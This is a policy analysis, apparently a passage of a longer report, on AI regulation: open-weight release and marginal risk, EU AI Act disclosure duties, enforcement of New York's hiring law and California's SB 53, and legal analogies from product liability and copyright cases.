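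Openness also helps competition. A start-up can build on a free model without paying for frontier training, and can move it from one hosting company to another. The developer also cannot withdraw a model that the start-up has already downloaded. When Anthropic disabled two hosted models in June 2026, all its customers lost access to them, but a firm running a downloaded model would have been able to keep using it.

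That permanence is also the main argument against open release. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users the full one. For an open release, a developer could publish only the filtered version. It could also delay the release. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so defenders might have that long to prepare for an ability after it first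 appeared in a hosted model.

### Marginal risk

Whether an open release is acceptable depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do without it. If a model only repeats information found in any library, withholding it prevents little harm. It is hard to decide what to compare a release with when judging its marginal risk.

In a hypothetical study, novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The success rate is 2% with a search engine, 5% with the best existing open model, and 6% with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by one percentage point compared with the best existing open model, but by four compared with the search engine.

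Comparing a release with existing models shows how much harm a regulator could prevent by blocking that release alone. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss. But if ten developers in turn each raise the success rate by one percentage point, each can truthfully call its contribution small, even though the rate rises from 5% to 15%. Comparing the release with a search engine reveals the total increase and shows how much stronger society's other defences need to become.

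SB 1047 avoided some of this problem because its exclusion for publicly accessible information applied only to information people could find in sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. A developer could not have excused its model by pointing to an equally dangerous one from another large developer, though it could still have pointed to smaller models, which the bill did not cover.

An experiment could measure a new model's marginal risk by randomly assigning novices to use a search engine, an existing model or the new model. Experts should first fine-tune both models to be as dangerous as possible, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning. Testing the new model with its refusals intact would show only how it behaves before anyone alters it.

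Such an experiment would detect large effects much more easily than small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 140 people in each group. For a rise from 5% to 6%, they would need about 8,000. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe.

A good trial could show whether a model gives novices substantial help with a particular task, and so whether a claim of low marginal risk is true today. It could not settle how much added danger is worth accepting in return for research and competition, and it would provide little evidence about what the model might do with tools that don't exist yet. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the trial when those tools appear and withdraw the model if the results are worse, but the developer of an open-weight model has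 to decide before release.

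## What developers must tell the firms that build on their models

A developer may learn a great deal about a model by testing it before release, but the firms that build on the model can use those findings only if the developer shares them. Suppose tests show that a model often overlooks the last pages of a long document. A vendor of hiring software that knew this could split each résumé into sections before sending it to the model, and an employer using the software could ask a recruiter to check the longest applications. Without the warning, the software might reject experienced applicants because the model missed qualifications on page four.

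Developers also need information from the firms that build on their models. A developer that doesn't know vendors are using its model to rank warehouse workers has little reason to test it on warehouse workers' résumés. Chris Reed and co-authors argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no firm in the chain has both the knowledge and the control it needs. Dividing duties among these firms works only if each firm knows enough to carry out its own.

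### The regulators' file and the vendor's file

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documentation, one that regulators can request and one for firms that build the model into their products or intend to. The second set must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers of many open models are exempt from both.

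artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* gives the minimum contents of the regulators' file, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* gives the minimum for downstream firms. For the vendor of a hiring tool, the two compare as follows:

| What the vendor wants to know | File for downstream firms | File for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer allow use in hiring? | Acceptable use policy | Acceptable use policy |
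| How long a résumé can the model read? | Maximum size of inputs | Format of inputs |
| What data did the developer train it on? | Type, origin and curation | Also the amount, how the developer obtained it, and any methods for detecting bias |
| How much computing did training take? | Not listed | Listed |
| How did the model do in the developer's tests? | Not listed | Listed, in more detail for models with systemic risk |
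| How does it rate older applicants for warehouse jobs? | Not listed | Not listed |

The vendor would receive enough to connect the model to its software, but very little about how well the model judges people.

The missing compute figure can matter to a firm that modifies a model heavily, because the Commission's one-third rule depends on it. The firm could estimate the figure from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but Annex XII covers only the number of parameters, so the firm may not be able to tell whether it has become the provider of a new model.

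Both lists are minimums, and the general duty to explain a model's limitations goes further. If a developer knows that its model gives older applicants lower scores, that is surely a limitation. But a developer that never tested for this has nothing to disclose about it, and Article 53 does not require it to run that test.

The EU's voluntary code of practice has a transparency chapter, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), which covers documentation for both downstream firms and regulators. Developers who sign it can record everything in a single form that marks which entries are for downstream firms and which are only for regulators. They also promise to answer a downstream firm's requests for further information it needs, normally within 14 days. For the vendor of a hiring tool, that promise is probably more useful than the form,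 provided the vendor knows what to ask.

### A contract for high-risk systems

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and each firm that supplies a model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The agreement can be far more specific than Annex XII. A hiring-tool vendor could ask for test results on résumés, a month's notice before the developer changes the model, and continued access to the old version while it tests the new one.

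The EU's amending regulation lets authorities fine firms that breach this duty, but for hiring tools it does not apply until December 2027. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also warns that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. A vendor might need agreements with the model's developer, a cloud company and the maker of a résumé parser, each of which has its own suppliers.

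Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. An open-model developer that does not have to give downstream firms Annex XII documentation could therefore still need a written agreement with every vendor that builds a high-risk system on its model, including vendors it does not know about. Standard terms in the model's licence might be enough, though the Act does not specify how such a developer should comply.

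The AI Act is more explicit about what must be disclosed about finished systems than about models. Under the amended text published by the AI Act Service Desk, an employer that rebuilds a vendor's hiring tool would have a clearer right to information about the tool's failures than the vendor has to information about the underlying model's failures.

### What developers disclose in practice

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs of the AI Act on Hugging Face. They collected the public repositories that users had created by 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. These held about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. About 4.2 million of the repositories had a card, the page where owners describe their work.

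The researchers searched the cards, discussions and descriptions of changes for the Act's name, number and abbreviation, and two of them classified every match. They discarded more than half the matches, many because "aia" is also the language code for Arosi. That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 changes. About one model card in 2,000 mentioned the Act.

Of the 1,394 cards, 1,128 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners said their model complied, and others reminded users in the EU that the Act applied to them. The statements were mostly about who was responsible and much less about how anyone had complied. In the discussions, users alleged violations in 15 threads, ten of them opened by the same person. One owner said it had withdrawn two old image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the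 Act.

These counts do not measure compliance. A developer can document a model well without naming the Act, or send the documentation to downstream firms privately, since Article 53 doesn't require the developer to publish it. The duty also doesn't apply to many of the models on the platform, and the researchers considered only English text.

The study is more informative about what a vendor can learn when choosing among free models. About a third of the models had no model card. The cards that exist may leave out what a hiring-tool vendor most needs. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier review of 100 model cards, which usually contained technical details but little about safety.

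Large developers are not consistently more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose publicly about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed some criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. A developer would need the information about use to warn its customers, and a vendor would need it to learn from other firms' mistakes.

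Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than the others. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they earned about five times as many points on average for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because business customers ask for the information. But there were only four such companies, so one very high score could account for much of the gap. Developers that publish their models' parameters can still disclose little else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, both major open developers, as quite opaque.

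### Is the information too general to help?

Reed and co-authors argued in July 2026 that even complete documentation would not reveal the risks of a particular deployment. The developer has to describe its model but does not have to predict how a bank's risks in Frankfurt will differ from those in London, and probably could not. Reed and co-authors assume that the developer must at least document known bias risks in its training data. Annex XII does not list this requirement, although the general duty to explain limitations may cover it.

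No developer can write the risk assessment for an employer it has never met, but general information can still be useful. For example, a warning that the model overlooks the end of long documents applies to every customer, and it gives a hiring-tool vendor something specific to test. The vendor and the employer would still have to find out how often the problem affects their applicants.

Microsoft funded the research. It sells AI models and the cloud services they run on, so the claim that developers cannot foresee their customers' risks would suit it. But the paper uses that claim to argue that regulation should cover suppliers more fully and require much more exchange of information.

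### Secrets, attackers and unread paperwork

Developers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and Article 53 protects confidential business information in what they give downstream firms. That protection is reasonable for a training method but much harder to justify for a table showing how a model rated résumés that differed only in birth date, which would help a rival very little. Yet Annex XII requires developers to disclose the model's architecture and size, which competitors would like to know, and omits the test results a vendor could use.

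The duty extends to firms that only intend to build on a model, so a developer cannot assume that every recipient is trustworthy. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could reach an attacker posing as a start-up, which is a good reason to give some results only to regulators. That reason does not apply to most of what a hiring-tool vendor needs, because knowing that a model misreads foreign qualifications doesn't help anyone break into a network.

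The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer. Reed and co-authors point out that a regulator can check whether a firm completed its documents without judging whether the documents made anyone safer. A small vendor that changes models twice a year might file each new document without reading it. Shorter documents and a list of changes since the last version would help, but a developer that fears a fine for leaving something out has a strong incentive to write longer documents.

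### Contracts, tests and reports from customers

British financial regulation shows that regulating customers can lead their suppliers to disclose information. Reed and co-authors describe rules requiring financial firms that outsource important work to ensure that the supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A small hiring-tool vendor has little bargaining power by itself, but if such a rule bound every vendor, a model developer that wanted to sell to the industry would have to take it seriously.

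Reed and co-authors expect suppliers to resist similar promises about AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Customers also need to know what to ask for in a contract. The EU's AI Office can publish free, voluntary contract templates for agreements with suppliers of tools and components, which would give small vendors a starting point. The amended Article 25 mentions AI models in the duty to have an agreement, but not in the sentence about the templates.

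Vendors can answer some questions better by testing the model than by reading a document from its developer. In the hiring test by Gao, Jiang and Yan, each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, and the researchers found the gaps without the developers' files. If each pair took 2,000 tokens and the developer charged $2 per million tokens, a vendor could repeat the test for about $100. Using its own instructions and job descriptions would make the results more relevant than the developer's.

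The EU has also removed a legal obstacle to such tests. To check a tool for ethnic bias, a firm may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amending regulation allows employers and model developers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The amending regulation doesn't require employers or developers to look for bias.

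A vendor cannot learn from testing a model what the developer plans to change next month or which failures other customers have found. Suppose an update makes a model worse at recognising foreign nursing qualifications, and fifty vendors each receive three complaints. Each vendor might dismiss its three as bad luck, but a developer that received all 150 would have good reason to investigate and could then warn the vendors that had received no complaints.

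The AI Act provides only part of this route. An employer that finds a serious risk in a high-risk tool must report it to the vendor, but the Act does not clearly require the vendor to tell the developer of the model inside. The employer also has reasons not to look hard for risks, because it must stop using the tool once it has grounds to think it is dangerous, and its own records may help prove that it broke other laws. Reed and co-authors describe how one finding of bias at a bank could lead to breaches of financial, data protection and AI rules at once.

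Regulators can reduce this incentive by being more lenient with firms that come forward, as Britain's data protection authority says it may. A developer could also collect reports without applicants' names and share only the pattern. Employers would still fear lawsuits, so the reports developers receive will probably understate the problem.

### Measuring whether information changes decisions

Researchers could test the value of disclosure by giving hiring-tool vendors a choice of two models, one of which has a known weakness on long résumés. Half the vendors, chosen at random, would receive only the minimum information that Annex XII requires, while the rest would also receive a page of test results and known failures. The researchers would record which model each vendor chose, whether it added a safeguard, and how accurately its finished tool ranked a set of applicants.

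If the extra page raised the share of vendors that avoided or fixed the weakness from 20% to 40%, a trial with about 80 vendors in each group would probably detect the difference. A third group could receive free access for testing but no extra documents. If that group did as well as the vendors given the extra page, lawmakers would have good reason to focus less on longer forms and more on access.

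A less controlled test will be possible when Article 25(4) starts to apply in December 2027. Regulators could ask vendors which information from developers led them to change a cut-off score, reject a model or delay a launch, and check the answers against dated records. They could also ask developers how many downstream firms requested further information and how many reported a fault. If almost no vendor can point to such a decision, the duty is producing paperwork with little effect on what vendors do.

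## Which rules can be administered and enforced

A developer's documentation helps a hiring-tool vendor only if someone checks that it exists and is accurate. Bias audits, safety frameworks and incident reports need checking too. A regulator has to find the firms a rule covers and see enough of their work to judge it. New York City has been trying to do this for one use of AI since July 2023, and California for frontier developers since January 2026.

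### New York City's hiring law

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices that Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

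An outsider who finds no audit for the other 373 employers cannot tell whether they broke the law or had no duty under it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets that test. If half of the 391 used a covered tool, about 9% of those employers complied. If only 20 did, 90% complied. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

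Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above four-fifths, the usual rule of thumb for discriminatory effect. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law doesn't require an employer to change anything when an audit reveals a gap, but a published gap could help a rejected applicant who sues.

The audits vary because the rules leave a lot to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also sometimes let an employer use data from other employers that have the same tool. That saves money because one audit can serve many customers, but it can hide a gap that appears only at an employer with an unusually strict cut-off.

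The state comptroller later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received two complaints. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The auditors also made 12 test calls to the city about hiring tools, and operators sent three of them to the right place.

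The New York State comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city department enforcing the law had most trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little proactive enforcement but has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

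### A job advertisement in Texas

Employers struggle to tell whether New York's law applies to them, even though it covers only one kind of decision. The proposed Texas law, HB 1709, would have covered many kinds. It would have applied to AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to a job, a loan, health care or other listed services, or on the cost or terms of these.

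Suppose a restaurant chain asks a chatbot to write a job advertisement for kitchen staff, and the chatbot adds a requirement for two years' experience. The chain has in effect decided who may apply, using a criterion the chatbot supplied. A capable cook without the experience has lost access to the job, even though nobody has applied yet and no software will rank the applicants. A similar argument applies if an advertising platform's AI chooses who sees the advertisement.

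A court might have found the effect too slight, or the chatbot's part in it too small. The chain would have had to guess how a court would rule before deciding whether it needed a risk management plan and an impact assessment. A cautious company might have written both for every chatbot it used, while a less cautious one wrote neither. Regulators would have found it hard to prove the less cautious company wrong without reconstructing how it wrote its advertisements.

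A developer can answer the equivalent question about a compute or spending threshold from its own records, although how to count compute and spending is disputed. The table compares the work each of the four rules requires of a regulator. The estimate for the spending trigger comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan.

| Rule | Firms covered | Can a firm tell? | What a regulator must examine | Expertise needed |
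|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Unknown | Depends on how much weight it gives the tool's score | How the employer hires, and the audit data | Employment statistics |
| Texas HB 1709 (proposed) | Most businesses that use AI in important decisions, except small ones | Often not without legal advice | Impact assessments, and the decisions behind them | Varies with each listed service |
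| California SB 53 | A few developers | Usually | The framework, and what happens inside the company | Model testing and computer security |
| $1 billion spending trigger | Five to ten American companies | Usually | Accounts, plus whatever the duties cover | Accounting, plus the expertise the duties require |

### Budgets and compliance costs

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the hiring law, has many other laws to enforce. It says it licenses more than 45,000 businesses in over 45 industries, and the hiring law can also cover employers without a licence. According to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial record of city hearings, the department has a preliminary budget of $73.4 million for the 2027 financial year, 425 active staff and about 40 enforcement lawyers. That is about $1,600 per licensed business, and more than 1,000 licensed businesses per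 enforcement lawyer.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. If the centre spent all $84 million on ten frontier developers, it would have $8.4 million for each. Advocates requested that sum, which is not a measurement of what supervision costs, and the centre would have other work. But the calculation illustrates how much more closely a government could examine each company when there are only a few.

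The regulated firms' costs are less certain. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the provider of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. A supporting study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm that has none, which would be a serious expense for a small vendor. Nobody can compare these forecasts with actual spending yet because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

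If compliance costs €6,500 per system, the providers of 10,000 systems would spend €65 million, not counting verification. A rule on ten frontier developers would cost as much only if each spent €6.5 million. SB 53 probably adds less than that for companies that were already writing safety frameworks, since its main duties are to publish documents, follow them and send reports. Independent testing at every stage of development, which California is now considering, would cost far more.

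### California's first year with SB 53

Many developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025. Twenty had promised to publish one, either at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul or later. Some of the twelve, such as South Korea's Naver, may have no duties under the California law. For the others, the law mainly turned a voluntary document into one that the company must follow.

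California's Office of Emergency Services opened a secure portal for incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, whether the office had received any reports. Snow replied that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He acknowledged that the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

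Bauer-Kahan thought these disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes her as saying it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law. Developers submit their summaries confidentially, so outsiders cannot check compliance either. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

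That is a fair reading of the statute, and a regulator cannot be blamed for not collecting reports the law does not require. The larger weakness is that nobody routinely checks whether developers follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, after OpenAI itself made it public. To win a penalty under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI violated one of the law's duties, for example by ignoring its own framework.

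Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, which he wrote and Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress at the time. His claim is plausible for the bill's yearly audits, because an auditor would have had a legal right to look inside the company. But a yearly audit could easily have missed warnings that began in late May and ended in a July break-in.

*Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and co-authors, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims. Disclosure has gone better than verification. Developers have published frameworks, but the state learned about the year's most important incidents the same way everyone else did. It responded quickly afterwards, with Snow's office briefing frontier developers on their reporting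 duties within weeks and starting to write procedures for responding to extreme incidents.

In November 2026, a state report recommended much stronger powers. According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Two laws that Newsom signed earlier in 2026 prepare for outside checks but don't require them. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but developers still won't have to hire one.

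### Few firms, but powerful ones

Regulators can identify a handful of companies more easily than thousands, which partly supports the argument, often made by supporters of model-level rules, that fewer companies are easier to regulate. California could brief the main frontier developers directly, whereas New York City cannot list the employers its hiring law covers. But finding out what happened inside a company is much harder than identifying it, even when a law covers only a few companies.

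OpenAI limited the outside study of the Hugging Face breach by subject as well as by date. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local also says they could study a period of 18 days, which is longer than Fortune reported but still too short to include the warnings in May. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI was careless would need to know about the matters that the agreement excluded.

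Large companies also influence the rules. The California Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators dropped audits from SB 53, raised its revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to reduce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies don't always push for weaker rules, and OpenAI has called for SB 53 to be strengthened since the breach. But under the present law, companies still write the frameworks that the state judges them against.

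Regulators and developers compete for the same experts, and a small agency can lose a large share of its expertise when two or three people leave. Among the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report about implementing SB 53, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen went to the Office of Emergency Services, which shows that the state can recruit such people too.

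The EU's AI Office has more staff and stronger powers than California's emergency office. It had more than 125 people in 2025, by the Commission's count, although some of them work on research and innovation policy. The AI Office could follow up the companies' voluntary disclosures with requests for information, whereas California's office had to rely on what the companies chose to tell it. An early test of the EU's powers will be whether companies respond to these requests with facts they would have preferred to keep private.

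### What sector regulators can already do

Supporters of use-level rules reply that existing agencies already understand hiring, lending and medicine. New York's experience counts against this claim, although the department that missed at least 16 problems in its review of 32 companies can enforce other rules. In the past year it carried out more than 52,000 inspections and won a $38.9 million settlement from Starbucks for violations of the city's rules on work schedules.

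Complying with shift-scheduling rules leaves records, and workers know when a manager has changed their shifts. A rejected job applicant has no such record. Experience enforcing scheduling rules does not help much with investigating a screening tool, because an inspector must first learn that the tool exists, then obtain data about applicants and judge whether the tool caused a difference between groups.

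Governments have trouble finding AI tools even in their own offices. An audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI systems they use (City & State New York, 2026). The city responded that its latest list contained a record number of algorithmic tools, but it cannot tell from the list alone whether the increase reflects better reporting or wider use.

Local Law 144 is a hard test of sector regulation because a general consumer and labour agency enforces its disclosure rule. A bank supervisor with examiners already inside a bank can ask to see how its lending software works, without waiting for a complaint. A medical regulator can demand test results before a device goes on sale. The claim about regulators' existing skill is therefore much more convincing for industries with licences and regular inspections than for hiring, where almost any business can be an employer.

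New York could narrow the gap by starting with the vendors instead of inspecting every employer. Workday was able to tell the court how many employers had enabled a disputed feature, although outsiders can't distinguish those employers from its other customers. If the city could require vendors to list the employers that use their scoring tools, a few dozen requests might identify most of these employers. The city would still have to find out how much weight each one gave the scores.

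### Records that would settle the argument

The student investigators' count is worth repeating with access to vendors' lists, so that researchers can see how many of the 391 employers used a scoring tool and calculate a real compliance rate. The comptroller could also review another random sample of companies after the city finishes its reforms. If city inspectors then found 15 of the 17 problems that independent auditors found, the failure of 2023 to 2025 would look like a slow start. If they still found only one or two, the law's design or the choice of agency would more likely be to blame.

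From January 2027, California must publish a yearly anonymised summary of incident reports. The number of reports alone won't show how well developers comply, because a low number could mean either that few incidents occurred or that developers didn't report them. A method biologists use to count animals could help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, and journalists and researchers working separately find 10 that the law required developers to report. If 5 of those 10 are among the 20, developers are reporting about half, and the true total is about 40. This estimate of the total will probably be too low, because dramatic incidents are more likely both to be reported to the state and to be covered in the press.

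Yearly audits in Illinois, which begin in 2028, will provide a further check. Most large developers will come under both Illinois's law and California's, so researchers cannot compare audited companies with unaudited ones, but they can count the broken promises that Illinois auditors find and California's officials missed. Frequent discoveries would strengthen the case for giving inspectors a right of access. Finding almost nothing after a thorough search would support the view that publication and the fear of embarrassment are enough.

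Regulators should also publish the staff hours and company compliance spending that went into finding each confirmed violation. A use-level rule could then prove better value even if it costs more in total, because it might protect many more people. Counting violations will not measure the benefit of model-level rules if their main purpose is to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Near misses would be better evidence, provided inspectors have enough access to learn of them before the company decides what to disclose.

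## What earlier general-purpose and dual-use technologies show

Opponents of model-level rules compare AI models to motors, hammers and internet protocols, which people can put to almost any use. Computing and Society observes that advocates of regulation tend to think first of how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Four questions help test these comparisons: does the hazard lie in the technology itself, can its maker foresee the harm, can its user detect the hazard, and can anyone recall the technology? Some hazards of AI lie in the model and others in its use. Developers can foresee kinds of misuse but not particular outcomes, users can rarely detect a model's hidden tendencies, and developers can recall only hosted models.

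### Motors and protocols

Ng's comparison of an AI model to an electric motor works well for foresight, since the maker of a standard motor cannot know where each one will be used. It works less well for the other questions. A motor turns a shaft in much the same way in every machine, it cannot give anyone instructions for building a bomb, and a buyer can measure its speed and temperature.

Some rules also apply to motors themselves. EU law on electrical equipment covers the risk of shock and fire, and both the EU and the United States set minimum efficiency standards for many motors, regardless of what the motors drive. These rules are light because a motor's own hazards are few and easy to test.

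Perault points out that lawmakers regulated the browsers and websites that people use, not the protocols behind the internet (TCP/IP), websites (HTTP) and email (SMTP). But a protocol is a published set of rules for exchanging data, so its closest counterpart in AI is a published training method, not a trained model, which is a product that a company has built and can test.

The comparison also leaves out the companies between the protocol and the user. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields American internet companies from liability for their users' copyright infringements if they meet certain conditions. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that a company hosting users' files must remove infringing material when a copyright owner notifies it. A company that only provides internet access has no such duty because it has nothing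 to remove. To keep the protection, both must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The conditions depend on what each company can control, and a developer that hosts its own model has at least as much control as a website host.

### Sony's video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 because people were using its Betamax recorder to copy their television programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). It held that a copying machine need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" for its sale to be lawful. The Betamax met this test because most owners recorded a programme to watch it once at a more convenient time, many copyright holders did not mind, and the two studios could not show that the practice was likely to harm them.

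Language models plainly have substantial lawful uses, so the Sony ruling seems to favour their developers. But the justices stressed that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the sale, which describes an open-weight developer fairly well but not one that answers every request on its own servers.

The Court was also interpreting a copyright statute that did not mention such machines. The majority thought Congress might look at the matter again, and wrote that it was "not our job to apply laws that have not yet been written". Congress later regulated the machines themselves in the 1998 Act, which required new VHS recorders to respond to a copy-protection signal but did not let broadcasters use the signal to stop people recording ordinary free television. *Sony* therefore limits what courts may infer from an old law, but it is not a reason for legislators to leave toolmakers unregulated.

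The later ruling in *Grokster* (2005) dealt with companies that knew more about their users. The Supreme Court held that a company that distributes software in order to promote infringement is liable, even if the software has lawful uses. The file-sharing companies had courted former users of Napster, a service the courts had effectively shut down. They had also made no attempt to filter out infringing files, although the Court said this failure would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

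The second ruling, in March 2026, is more useful to developers of hosted models. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about infringing users over two years, and Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Knowing that some customers would infringe did not make Cox liable, because it had neither induced infringement nor offered a service tailored to it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

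Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which of its customers would infringe, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could cut off those it learned were infringing. A developer that keeps serving an account after reports of fraud is more like Cox than Sony. But *Cox* is a copyright ruling, and the majority was reluctant to extend liability beyond its precedents without instructions from Congress. The ruling would not prevent Congress from requiring developers to monitor for cyberattacks.

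### Sound parts in faulty products

Under American product liability law, suppliers of sound parts are mostly not liable for harm caused by the finished product. This rule appears in section 5 of a Restatement by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted that section as an accurate statement of Tennessee law in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Even a supplier that substantially participates in integrating a sound part into a product's design is liable only if the integration makes the product defective and the defect causes the harm.

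The law firm Hodgson Russ lists valves, switches, chains, resins and sand among the Restatement's examples. Without the rule, a maker of switches would need enough expertise to check the design of every machine its customers built, although each customer is already responsible for its own machine. The same reasoning would protect a model developer when a hiring-tool vendor chooses a bad ranking formula, but not when the model itself is defective. Courts have hardly begun to decide what makes a language model defective.

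The California Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016) shows another limit on the rule that protects suppliers of parts. Ramos, a foundry worker, said that fumes from molten metal and dust from plaster, sand and other mould materials had scarred his lungs. The suppliers argued that they had only provided raw materials for someone else's products. The court held that the rule did not protect them, because the materials had allegedly injured Ramos directly while he used them as the suppliers intended. It did not decide whether the materials were defective. By analogy, a developer would have a weaker claim to protection when its model's answer harms the person who asked than when a vendor's faulty design causes the harm.

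Some equipment is safe when it leaves the factory but needs a dangerous part to work. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had supplied the Navy with pumps and turbines that needed asbestos, which the Navy often added later. Two veterans developed cancer. The manufacturers argued that they had no duty to warn about a part they had not supplied. The appeals court would have held them responsible for any later addition they could foresee.

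The justices rejected both positions. They thought a duty based on foreseeability alone would force manufacturers to imagine countless combinations and would give users too many warnings. They ruled that a manufacturer must still warn if its product requires the part, it has reason to know the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise the danger.

The ruling covers only maritime law, but its reasoning also fits AI agents. The justices thought the maker of the finished equipment would often be in a better position to warn of dangers than the maker of a part, though they left open whether the part's maker might sometimes have to warn too. Similarly, a firm whose agent software needs a language model to work knows that someone will add one, and it usually knows more about the finished agent than the model's developer does.

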